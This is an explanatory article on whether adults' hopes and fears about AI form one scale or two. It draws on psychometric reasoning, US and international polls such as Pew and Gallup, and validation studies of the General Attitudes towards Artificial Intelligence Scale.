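# Public perceptions of AI's benefits and harms among adults, and whether hopes and fears are separate beliefs

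## What would it mean for hopes and fears about AI to be separate?

Public perceptions of artificial intelligence (AI) are the benefits and harms that people expect from it, for themselves or for society. Pollsters usually ask about them in a question or two, while psychologists write longer questionnaires and combine the answers into scores. Both have to decide whether hopeful and fearful answers belong on the same scale. Some researchers treat hope and fear as opposite ends of one scale, so that more of one means less of the other. Others treat them as separate, so that a person can have any combination of the two.

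Ruth, an invented respondent, has two children at school. She expects AI to give them lessons paced to each child. She also expects it to put people out of work, expose private information and leave people with less reason to look after one another. One number may not be enough to describe her view.

Each of Ruth's expectations is a belief, something she takes to be true or likely. Her expectation about lessons is a positive belief and the others are negative. An attitude is broader. *Contemporary AI attitude scale research* (Olpak, 2026) uses a standard definition from social psychology, in which an attitude is a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour. Beliefs, feelings and intentions to act all contribute to that evaluation.

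An attitude is a construct, a psychological quantity that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers to several questions. Each statement in a questionnaire is an item, and a group of items that researchers score together is a subscale. Here are four invented items, with answers from Ruth and from Tom, who has barely thought about AI and ticks the midpoint every time.

| Item (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Ruth's answer | Ruth, negative items reversed | Tom's answer |
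|---|---|---|---|
| AI will give children lessons that suit them | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| AI will improve health care | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| AI will cost many people their jobs | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AI will weaken the bonds between people | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The third column shows reverse scoring. The researcher subtracts each answer to a negative item from 6, so that 5 becomes 1, 3 stays 3, and a high number always means a favourable view. Ruth and Tom then both average 3, so a single score does not distinguish them. With two subscales and no reversing, Ruth scores 5 for both hope and fear, and Tom scores 3 for both.

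That matters only if many people are like Ruth. If nearly everyone who hopes for a lot from AI also fears little, the second score is mostly redundant and the single number is the better summary.

### One line or two

The one-dimensional view is much older. Priester and Petty (1996) trace it to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1928 work, and researchers have since typically placed attitudes on a line from negative to positive, with neutral in between. The clearest defenders of this view for AI are Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Attitudes towards AI* that splitting AI attitudes into several scores makes results harder to interpret, and that separate subscales for acceptance and fear "merely cover different poles of the same spectrum". Their 12-item questionnaire yields one score. It mixes favourable and unfavourable statements to cover the whole range from aversion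 to enthusiasm, and to stop acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with whatever a statement says, from distorting the total.

On the two-dimensional view, hope and fear are separate scales, and Ruth is high on both. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes research on general AI attitudes as increasingly supporting this view. Two-dimensional questionnaires are also more common than one-dimensional ones. Olpak reviewed 51 studies of AI attitude scales published between 2022 and June 2026 and found 22 with two dimensions, nine with one and eight with three.

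That count is weak evidence about how people think, though. Nearly half of the 51 studies adapted or validated an existing questionnaire, so a few popular designs recur. A scale's two dimensions are also not always hope and fear. One medical scale in Olpak's review has the dimensions "operational and workforce impact" and "clinical benefits". Other scales divide attitudes into thoughts, feelings and intentions, each of which can be favourable or unfavourable, so that division doesn't show whether hope and fear are separate.

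### Cacioppo and Berntson's account

The main theoretical case for two dimensions predates research on AI attitudes. Cacioppo and Berntson (1994), in *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, reviewed evidence on how people and other organisms distinguish threats from things that benefit them. They concluded that a single scale from bad to good leaves too much out. In their model, one process responds to what is attractive about a thing and another to what is threatening. Either process can rise, fall or stay the same, which allows three patterns.

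In the reciprocal pattern, hope rises as fear falls, or the reverse. Suppose an AI system detects a tumour early in Ruth's mother, and Ruth becomes more hopeful about AI and less afraid of it. In the uncoupled pattern, only one changes. Ruth reads that a chatbot company has leaked its users' conversations, and she fears more for her privacy but is just as hopeful about what AI could do for her children's lessons. In the nonreciprocal pattern, both change in the same direction. Ruth watches an AI agent finish a week of her office's paperwork in an afternoon, and she now expects more from AI and worries more about her job. Both could also fall, for example if she came to think that AI's effects had been exaggerated.

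Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson (1999), in *The Affect System Has Parallel and Integrative Processing Components*, gave an evolutionary argument for the model. If the two processes always moved in opposite directions, the system would have only three possible changes of state: better, worse or the same. A single process could produce all three, so there would have been no reason for two to evolve. If each process can rise, fall or stay the same independently, there are nine possible combinations. The argument makes two processes plausible, but it cannot show how often they change independently.

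People often seem simply for or against something because action is usually one-dimensional. A person approaches a thing or withdraws from it, so the brain has to combine the positive and negative evaluations into one net inclination. Cacioppo and colleagues compare this to an arm. The biceps and triceps pull in opposite directions and the forearm can only bend or straighten, but tensing both muscles at once stiffens the arm without moving it. Indifference and strong ambivalence likewise produce the same middling response, which is the problem with Ruth's and Tom's averages.

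The model therefore includes the one-dimensional view as a special case, which Cacioppo and colleagues expected to be common. They looked at ratings of several hundred photographs of things such as cute dogs and dirty dishes, and the vast majority showed the reciprocal pattern. They also cite an older finding that after people choose between two similarly appealing options, they play up the merits of their choice and play down its faults. If the same holds for AI, the views of people who have already decided to use or avoid it should look more one-dimensional than those of people who are still deciding.

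Critics doubted that the exceptions were real. Donald Green and colleagues argued in the 1990s that when positive and negative items share an answer format, people's habits in using that format push both sets of answers in the same direction, which hides part of the true negative correlation. Cacioppo and colleagues answered with a study by Thomas Nelson, who modelled those shared habits statistically. Students' positive and negative feelings towards the poor still formed two factors, while their feelings towards African Americans needed only one. Because the structure differed between targets even with the same method and the same kind of respondent, the structure of attitudes towards AI has to come from data about AI.

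Researchers also disagree about whether people can have pleasant and unpleasant feelings at the same time. *Eliciting mixed emotions* reports that those who place feelings on a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant attribute apparent mixtures to measurement problems or respondents' expectations. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* used brain scans to compare this account with one that treats pleasant and unpleasant feelings as separate. It found neither obviously better, and each explained activity in largely different brain regions.

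The three patterns describe changes within one person, while most surveys compare different people at one moment. A one-off survey can show whether hope and fear are correlated across a population, but not which pattern holds within an individual. For example, three adults might have hope and fear scores of 4 and 2, 3 and 3, and 2 and 4. If a year of AI news adds one point to every score, they become 5 and 3, 4 and 4, and 3 and 5. Hope and fear have risen together within each person, but the correlation across the three is −1 in both years because the more hopeful adults are less fearful.

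### Reading the statistics

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It runs from −1 (the higher one score, the lower the other, without exception) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that the other can account for, so hope accounts for 64% of the variation in fear at a correlation of −0.8, but only 9% at −0.3. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one line and questionnaires measured them perfectly, their correlation would be −1.

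Factor analysis extends this idea to many items at once, explaining the correlations among them by a smaller number of unseen dimensions called factors. In exploratory factor analysis, the researcher uses the data to work out how many factors there are and which items belong to each. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies the factors in advance and tests whether they reproduce the correlations in the data (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, 2023).

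A loading is the strength of the link between an item and its factor. Suppose each of the four items above has a loading of 0.8 and the hope and fear factors correlate at −0.3. Two items on the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Two items on different factors correlate at 0.8 × −0.3 × 0.8, or about −0.19.

| | Lessons | Health care | Job loss | Weaker bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 1 | 0.64 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
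| Health care | 0.64 | 1 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Job loss | −0.19 | −0.19 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Weaker bonds | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.64 | 1 |

A single factor cannot produce this table. With one factor, each correlation would be the product of two loadings, so the product of the two 0.64s would equal the product of two of the −0.19s. The products are 0.41 and 0.04. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale, all the −0.19s would be −0.64 and the two products would be equal.

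Real data never match a model exactly, so researchers use fit indices to measure the mismatch. They start with chi-square, which grows with both the mismatch and the sample size. A correct model should have a chi-square of about the same size as its degrees of freedom, which are the number of correlations minus the number of values the model estimates from them. For 501 adults whose answers gave the table above, a one-factor model has a chi-square of roughly 235 with 2 degrees of freedom.

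The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) expresses this misfit per degree of freedom and per person. Here it is the square root of (235 − 2) ÷ (2 × 500), or 0.48. By convention, values under 0.05 are very good and values over 0.1 are poor. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one that assumes the items are all unrelated. That baseline model has a chi-square of about 555 with 6 degrees of freedom, so the CFI is 1 − (235 − 2) ÷ (555 − 6), or 0.58. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. The two-factor model reproduces the table exactly, so its RMSEA is 0 and its CFI is 1.

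Published results are rarely so clear-cut, and there is some reason to doubt the cutoffs. Goretzko and colleagues point out that the cutoffs come from simulations of a narrow range of conditions, and that poorly measured items can make a wrong model appear to fit well. Using the indices to choose between two models of the same data is safer than using them to pass or fail one model. But the one-factor model is the two-factor model with the correlation between factors fixed at −1, so the two-factor model can never fit worse, and the comparison has to consider how much better it fits.

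Reliability is how consistently a set of items measures something. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. By convention 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent. *Validation of the Postgraduate Hospital Educational Environment Measure (PHEEM)* sets out those bands, but it also makes the common mistake of treating alpha as a measure of whether items share one dimension. If ten hopeful and ten fearful items correlate as in the table, and the fearful ones are reverse scored, the total of all twenty has an alpha of 0.93. That counts as excellent, even though the total combines two factors correlated at only −0.3.

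### What would count as evidence

The simplest evidence that hopes and fears are separate is a weak correlation between positive and negative beliefs, but measurement error also weakens correlations. Two scales cannot be expected to correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The Attitude towards Artificial Intelligence scale has two items on acceptance and three on fear, and *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports alphas of 0.65 and 0.66 for them. Even if acceptance and fear were perfect opposites, these scales would correlate at only about −0.65. A correlation of −0.6 would therefore be consistent with acceptance and fear being opposite ends of a single dimension, while −0.2 would be hard to reconcile with that view.

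If two factors fit the data better than one, that is stronger evidence that hopes and fears are separate, because factor analysis removes much of the random noise. But it does not remove wording effects, in which items correlate because of how they are phrased. In most questionnaires the hopeful items are also the favourably worded ones, so a hope factor and a wording factor would look the same.

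If different factors predict hope and fear, that is evidence that the two are separate. If they were opposite ends of a single scale, anything that raised hope would lower fear by a corresponding amount. It would be hard to explain with a single scale if, for example, more educated people were more hopeful but no more or less fearful.

Hopes and fears can have different links to behaviour without being separate beliefs. The psychotherapy study reports that acceptance goes with more willingness to use AI products and fear with less, but we would also expect this if hope and fear were opposite ends of a single scale. Better evidence that they are separate would be that fear still predicts willingness among people with equal hope, or that it predicts some other behaviour, such as support for regulation, that hope does not.

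The sign of a correlation between hope and fear depends on how the researchers scored the negative items. In the toy example, a two-item hope score and a two-item fear score correlate at −0.23. If the fear items are reverse-scored, the same answers give +0.23, because the second score then measures lack of fear. A positive correlation may therefore mean that hopeful people are more afraid or that they are less afraid, so readers need to check the scoring before interpreting any of these results.

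Studies that use the same questionnaire sometimes differ in whether they score hopes and fears separately. The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale has 12 positive and 8 negative items. *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* reports that researchers reverse the negative items so that high scores are favourable on both subscales, and that the scale's developers advise against a single total. Yet *AI literacy and attitudes among maternal and child health nurses* adds all 20 items into one total from 20 to 100. On that total, someone who strongly agreed with every positive and every negative item would score 68, and someone who chose the midpoint every time would score 60.

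## What good and what harm do adults expect from AI?

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, has asked US adults the same basic question since 2021. Respondents say whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The figures below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

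| Dates of survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. The later change in wording probably mattered little, because the December 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same result as in 2021.

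Nearly all of the change in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, the first months in which the public could use ChatGPT. Concern has been level since then. The increase from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026 could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 points (the margin was 1.6 points for the 2025 survey and 1.8 for the 2026 survey, which had 3,488 respondents). Although the total has been level, McClain and Park found opposite changes by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

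Asking people whether they are more excited or more concerned about AI doesn't measure hope and fear separately. Someone who hopes for a lot and fears a lot would answer "equally", and so would someone who has barely thought about AI. The question also can't explain why the share of Americans answering "more concerned than excited" jumped in 2023. Someone whose hope and fear were both 4 out of 5 would switch to that answer if their fear rose to 5 or if their hope fell to 3. Americans may have become more afraid of AI, less hopeful about it, or both.

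Americans are also unusually worried. Pew asked its question in 25 countries in spring 2025 for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, while only 16% of adults in South Korea and 19% in India were mainly concerned, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*. Pew's 2026 survey covered 37 countries. Concern has grown in some of them and is especially widespread in high-income countries, according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). Most of the detailed figures below are American, so they may not apply to adults elsewhere.

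### What people expect in each area

Job loss is the harm on which polls agree most. When Pew asked in June 2026 how AI would affect the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, 71% expected fewer, up from 64% in August 2024. Another 5% expected more, 10% expected not much difference and 14% were not sure. Gallup asked about the next decade in May 2026, and nearly eight in ten expected fewer jobs while 6% expected more, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Pew's 37-country survey found that more people expect job loss than job growth outside the United States too.

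CBS News (2026) got a more hopeful result when it asked 2,064 US adults on 13–15 May 2026 whether AI will increase, decrease or have no effect on the total number of jobs in the country. It found that 18% expected an increase, 65% a decrease and 17% no effect. These add up to 100%, with no one recorded as unsure, which accounts for part of the gap with Pew, where 14% were unsure. It could account for the whole gap only if nearly all of that 14% would have said "increase", which is hard to believe. The CBS question also set no time horizon, and people may expect new jobs soon and losses later.

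These questions are about the number of jobs in the country. Someone who expects fewer jobs may not expect to lose their own, and may not think fewer jobs would be bad if AI did the work well and people shared the gains.

**Privacy.** Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults on 17–23 February 2026. Of these, 71% expected the increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure, 3% expected it to make it more secure, 10% saw little difference and 16% were not sure. In a later Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted on 9–13 October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

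*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's most detailed results on relationships, creativity and problem solving. Pew surveyed 5,023 US adults on 9–15 June 2025 and asked how the increased use of AI in society would affect people's ability to do four things.

| Ability | Better (%) | Worse (%) | Neither (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
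| Solve problems | 29 | 38 | 15 | 17 |
| Make difficult decisions | 19 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Think creatively | 16 | 53 | 16 | 16 |
| Form meaningful relationships with other people | 5 | 50 | 25 | 20 |

More people expected harm than good on all four, but the margins varied widely. For problem solving, about four people expected harm for every three who expected good, while for relationships the ratio was ten to one. Even if a questionnaire covered only fears, its results would therefore depend on which fears it included.

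In the same survey, 51% were extremely or very concerned that people will become worse at doing things on their own because of AI. Only 21% were that concerned about people missing chances to improve their lives because they are too reluctant to use it. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 62% saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI.

Pew's question about relationships covers ties between people who know each other, not solidarity, which is the readiness to support strangers. The Ipsos item closest to solidarity is about economic inequality, and 54% saw a high risk that AI will increase it. But that is a belief about incomes, and someone who expects greater inequality could also expect people to look after one another more in response.

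**Learning.** Polls offer less evidence on learning, and it is mixed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on a telephone poll in March 2026, reports that a growing number of Americans see more harm than good in AI's impact on education. Yet in Pew's February 2026 survey, 28% of adults said that using chatbots helps how informed they are, and 5% said that it hurts. About half of adults use chatbots, so the 28% are a majority of users.

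The two results are compatible if people think education is more than getting information. One teacher in her forties told Pew she feared that children would let AI do the hard work that real learning requires. Ruth could share that fear and still expect her own children to benefit from lessons that move at their pace. A question about AI's net effect on education would make her weigh the expected harm against the expected benefit and give a single answer.

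**Health care.** Opinion is most evenly balanced on health care. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on the same June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults as the latest concerned-or-excited figures. Americans were split on whether AI in health and medicine will improve or worsen patients' outcomes. About three in ten thought it could improve access to care, about half thought it would make patients' health information less secure, and large shares were unsure. Pasquini's summary of the report (2026) adds that 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected an improvement.

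Within this one area, the answers range from an even split to nearly five to one against AI. Only an analysis of each person's answers, not these totals, can show whether individuals hold mixed views. The three in ten who expect better access could all be among the half who expect worse relationships, or the two groups could be entirely separate, since their shares add up to less than 100%.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 poll, describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI and concerned that it may take jobs.

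### Society and oneself

People are more hopeful about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For the impact on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%. In the Ipsos poll in October, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, but 49% said it was bad for them personally and 50% said it was good. In both polls, the percentage of positive answers minus the percentage of negative answers was 16 points higher for the personal question than for the one about society.

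A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults, conducted on 7–16 October 2025, found a similar gap. In that survey, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. Self-flattery cannot be the whole explanation, because the comparison doesn't involve respondents' own lives. The word "society" may bring to mind harms that do not fall on any one person, such as false information in elections.

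The contrast is sharpest for creativity. In 2025, more than three times as many adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively as expected it to make them better (table above). But in February 2026, 21% of adults said chatbots help their own creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. Most chatbot users reported no effect on their relationships. Of all adults, 6% said chatbots help their relationships, 7% said chatbots hurt them and 35% said neither. The 2025 and 2026 figures are not strictly comparable, because only users could report an effect on themselves and Pew's 2025 question was about every kind of AI. People who had found chatbots harmful may also have stopped using them.

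Hope and fear about AI would look more independent than they are if a questionnaire's hopeful items were mostly about the respondent ("AI could make my work easier") and its fearful items were mostly about society ("AI will put people out of work"). Someone could then score high on both without having mixed feelings about the same thing. To test fairly whether hope and fear are separate, researchers need to ask about benefits and harms that affect the same people.

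### How the answer options change the result

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from 2026, all with randomly recruited samples. He left out polls of self-selected volunteers, which can be badly biased. All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap varied widely. Four of the surveys are below.

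| Poll, 2026 | Adults | Negative answer (%) | Positive answer (%) | All other answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited: 52 | More excited than concerned: 9 | 39 |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270 | More harm than good: 39 | More good than harm: 9 | 52 |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm: 55 | More good: 34 | 11 |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Bad for society: 57 | Good for society: 42 | 1 |

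Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, which 37% and 52% of their respondents chose, respectively. Ipsos did not offer one, and without it both other shares were larger than in Gallup. The positive share was 33 points higher (42% against 9%), and the negative share was 18 points higher (57% against 39%). If the two samples had the same views, nearly two thirds of the people who chose Gallup's middle answer would give a positive answer when they had to choose a side.

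The two samples were asked slightly different questions, five months apart. The wording of the options is probably the main reason their results differ. The passage of time is unlikely to be, because Quinnipiac's poll came before Gallup's and its result is close to that of Ipsos. Roser's conclusion that negative views outnumber positive ones is sound, but the ratio of more than five to one in Pew's data is much less secure because it leaves out more than a third of adults, many of whom may lean slightly towards hope.

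The trend over time also depends on the question. Pew's figure for concern barely changed between 2023 and 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share saying that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). Most of this change was offset by the share choosing "equal amounts of harm and good", which was 50% in 2023, 57% in May 2025 and 52% a year later. The two trends may differ because Pew asks how people feel about AI's spread through daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge AI's effects. A person can decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about having more of it.

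Questions about a single fear vary just as much. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is a risk. A month later, only 33% told Ipsos that there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. These results are compatible, because people can reasonably be somewhat concerned about a disaster they think unlikely. The combined 73% measures worry and is weak evidence of how probable people think the event is.

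### Asking the same people in three ways

In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults its usual three-way question, then asked them to rate the benefits and the risks of AI for society separately, and then asked many of them to explain a rating in their own words. Comparing these answers avoids the doubt that comes from comparing polls with different samples and dates. The full wording and results are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025).

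On the three-way question, 38% said they were equally concerned and excited. On the separate ratings, which ran from "very low" to "very high", 57% rated the risks as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits that way, and only 15% rated both that way. So even if all of that 15% answered "equally", another 23% gave the same answer without rating both as high. Some of them probably thought both were medium. Others may have been unsure, since 11% were not sure about the risks and 15% were not sure about the benefits, and the three-way question had no "not sure" option.

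The "equally" answer is therefore a poor measure of ambivalence, or holding strong positive and strong negative beliefs at once. Separate ratings measure it better and also allow a rough first test of whether hope and fear are related. The table is calculated from the three published figures of 57%, 25% and 15%.

| | Benefits high (%) | Benefits not high (%) | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks high | 15 | 42 | 57 |
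| Risks not high | 10 | 33 | 43 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Of the 57 people who saw high risks, 15 (26%) also saw high benefits, compared with 10 of the 43 others (23%). Knowing that someone sees high risks from AI therefore barely helps predict whether they see high benefits. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale, people who saw high risks should have been much less likely to see high benefits.

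This result fits the two-dimensional view better, but the evidence is limited. People who were unsure count as "not high" on both ratings, which makes the two look more alike than they are. If everyone who was unsure about the risks was also unsure about the benefits, and we leave them out, the comparison becomes 26% against 31% (10 out of 32), a weak negative relation. Each rating also comes from a single question, and Pew showed each respondent the same answer options in the same order for both, so random error and shared answering habits could be hiding part of a true negative correlation.

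Pew got very different answers when it asked open questions. It asked half of the sample about benefits and the other half about risks, and only people who had given a high or low rating had to explain it. Of the 1,515 who explained why they rated the risks as high, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, mostly by making people dependent or lazy. Another 18% mentioned its effect on the accuracy of information, and 17% mentioned human control over AI. Only 9% mentioned job loss, 3% privacy or security, and 2% a loss of social connection.

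These figures are much lower than those from closed questions. In the same survey, half of all adults expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. The results differ because a closed question measures whether people agree with an idea the pollster suggests, while a request for the "main reason" measures what comes to mind first. A belief can therefore be widespread even if few people give it as their main reason.

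A 2025 study in which 330 US adults volunteered their own hopes and fears shows the same gap. Job loss came up 144 times and reduced social connection 11 times, so at most about 3% of participants mentioned reduced social connection. Job loss was a far more common answer than in Pew's survey, perhaps because people listing their fears can name several, while people giving a main reason usually name one.

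Very few people express mixed feelings in their answers to the open questions, either. Of the people who rated AI's benefits as high, 15 out of 25, or 60%, rated its risks as high too. But when Pew asked 687 of the people who saw high benefits to explain their rating, only 2% wrote that there were both benefits and risks. That isn't surprising, since Pew had asked them to justify a favourable answer. But researchers who count only what people volunteer will find far less ambivalence than researchers who ask people to rate benefits and risks separately.

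One result from the open questions favours the view that hope and fear are opposite ends of a single scale. Pew asked 421 people why they had rated AI's benefits as low. The most common explanation, from 32%, was that AI erodes human abilities and connections, and another 7% mentioned job loss. Both are harms, and neither is a reason to think the benefits are small. Some people seem to answer a question about benefits by judging whether AI is good overall, after subtracting the harms. Because their low ratings already include their fears, hope and fear may look more like opposites than they are.

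## Do answers about AI fall into a positive and a negative factor?

Pew's separate ratings of benefits and risks suggested that hope and fear are only weakly related, but Pew asked just one question about each. Questionnaires with several items on each allow a better test. Researchers in many countries have run this test on the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), a 20-item questionnaire by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, psychologists at the University of Chester.

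### How the scale took shape

Schepman and Rodway (2020), in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, gave 100 employed adults 32 statements about AI, covering practical benefits, emotional reactions and concerns. An exploratory factor analysis of the answers produced two factors, one of favourable statements and one of unfavourable ones. The researchers then dropped 12 statements that loaded on neither factor or on both, leaving 12 positive and 8 negative items.

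A sample of 100 is small for grouping 32 statements. The statements have 496 correlations between them, each with a standard error of about 0.1. A true correlation of 0.3 could come out as 0.1 or 0.5, so chance may have shaped some of the groupings. Testing the same structure on new people shows whether the groupings appear again.

It does not discuss how dropping items that load on both factors affects the results. If people who agreed that "AI will make the world a better place" had more hope and less fear, that would be some evidence that hope and fear are near opposites, but this procedure would remove the item. The remaining items each relate mainly to hope or to fear, so they probably make the two look somewhat more separate than they are.

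The 2020 study also compared general attitudes with views of particular uses. Schepman and Rodway took examples of AI tasks from British newspapers, such as helping to detect life on other planets and providing psychotherapy for people with phobias. They asked respondents how comfortable they were with AI doing each task and how capable they thought it was. Comfort strongly predicted general attitudes, and perceived capability was a weaker predictor. Respondents liked uses that involve large amounts of data, as in astronomy, and disliked uses that call for human judgement, such as counselling. A GAAIS score therefore seems to reflect how comfortable people are with AI doing things more than how capable they think it is.

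### What the items ask

The table gives four positive and four negative items, with their loadings in two British samples from 2021. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers to that item that the factor accounts for.

| Item | Subscale | Loading, March and June 2021 | Loading, July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" | Positive | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| "Much of society will benefit from a future full of Artificial Intelligence" | Positive | 0.77 | 0.67 |
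| "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job" | Positive | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| "Artificially intelligent systems can perform better than humans" | Positive | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" | Negative | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous" | Negative | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people" | Negative | 0.48 | 0.47 |
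| "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" | Negative | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The negative factor is mostly a feeling of unease. In the first sample it accounted for 72% of the variation in whether people found AI sinister (a loading of 0.85, squared), but only 10% of the variation in whether they thought it makes many errors. The other negative item with a strong loading is about shivering with discomfort at the thought of future uses of AI. Items about specific harms, such as spying and unethical use by organisations, have weaker loadings. The GAAIS therefore measures attitudes, which include feelings and intentions, and its results do not necessarily apply to beliefs about particular benefits and harms.

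Some of the positive items also don't clearly measure hope. A person's positive score rises if they agree that AI can perform better than humans, or that an AI agent would be better than an employee in many routine jobs. Someone who fears mass unemployment might agree with both, because AI is a greater threat to jobs it can do well.

### Testing the two factors on new people

Schepman and Rodway (2022), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, tested the two-factor structure on 304 UK adults recruited through the online platform Prolific in mid-March and mid-June 2021. None had taken part in the 2020 study. This time the researchers used confirmatory factor analysis, assigning the 12 positive items to one factor and the 8 negative items to another, and allowing the two factors to correlate.

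The two-factor model is fitted to the 190 correlations between the 20 items. It has 20 loadings and one correlation between the factors, which leaves 169 degrees of freedom. Its chi-square was 223, so the RMSEA is the square root of (223 − 169) ÷ (169 × 303), or 0.032. The CFI was 0.987. Both values are well inside the usual limits.

A good fit for two factors doesn't show that one factor fits badly, so Schepman and Rodway compared the two models using the expected cross-validation index. It estimates how badly a model fitted to one sample would reproduce the correlations in another sample of the same size, so lower is better. The index is the chi-square plus 2 for every value the model estimates, a penalty for complexity, all divided by the sample size minus one. The two-factor model estimates 41 values (20 loadings, 20 amounts of variation that the factors leave unexplained, and the correlation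 between the factors), so its index is (223 + 82) ÷ 303, or 1.007.

The index for the one-factor model was 2.308, which implies a chi-square of roughly 620 with 170 degrees of freedom. Estimating the correlation between hope and fear, instead of treating them as perfect opposites, therefore reduced the chi-square by about 400. If they were perfect opposites, the reduction would have been about 1 at most.

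In early July 2021 Schepman and Rodway repeated the analysis on another 300 UK adults, after changing the answer labels "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" to "agree" and "disagree". The two-factor model fitted almost perfectly (chi-square 175 on 169 degrees of freedom, CFI 0.998, RMSEA 0.011). The cross-validation index, where lower is better, was again lower for two factors (0.862) than for one (1.700).

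The one-factor model fitted clearly worse than the two-factor model in both samples. Its implied RMSEA is about 0.09 in the first sample and 0.07 in the second, and many researchers accept anything below 0.08. Someone who tested only a one-factor model on the July data could therefore have reported an adequate fit. Comparing the models directly shows that two factors fit better.

### How closely hope and fear are related

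In the first 2021 sample, the two subscales correlated at 0.397 with the negative items reverse scored, so people who hoped for more from AI tended to fear it less. But each score accounted for only 16% of the variation in the other.

Measurement error partly explains this low figure. The errors in the two subscales are unrelated, so they add variation to each score without making the scores rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two subscales' reliabilities. The correction for unreliability divides the observed correlation by that square root to estimate the true correlation.

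Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.82 for the negative one. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.397 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities (0.85) corrects it for measurement error and gives about 0.47. If hope and fear were opposite ends of one scale, the corrected correlation would be 1 and the observed one about 0.85, more than twice what Schepman and Rodway found.

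Confirmatory factor analysis makes a similar correction as part of the model, and it estimated the correlation between the factors at 0.49. The paper calls this number the factors' "covariance", which is the same as their correlation because the model sets each factor's variance to 1. The paper also gives 0.397 as the correlation between the factors, but that is the correlation between the subscale scores.

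The relation was somewhat stronger in the July sample. The subscales correlated at 0.48 and the alphas were 0.85 and 0.82, so the corrected correlation is 0.57, the same as the model's estimate. With about 300 people in each sample, the difference between 0.49 and 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

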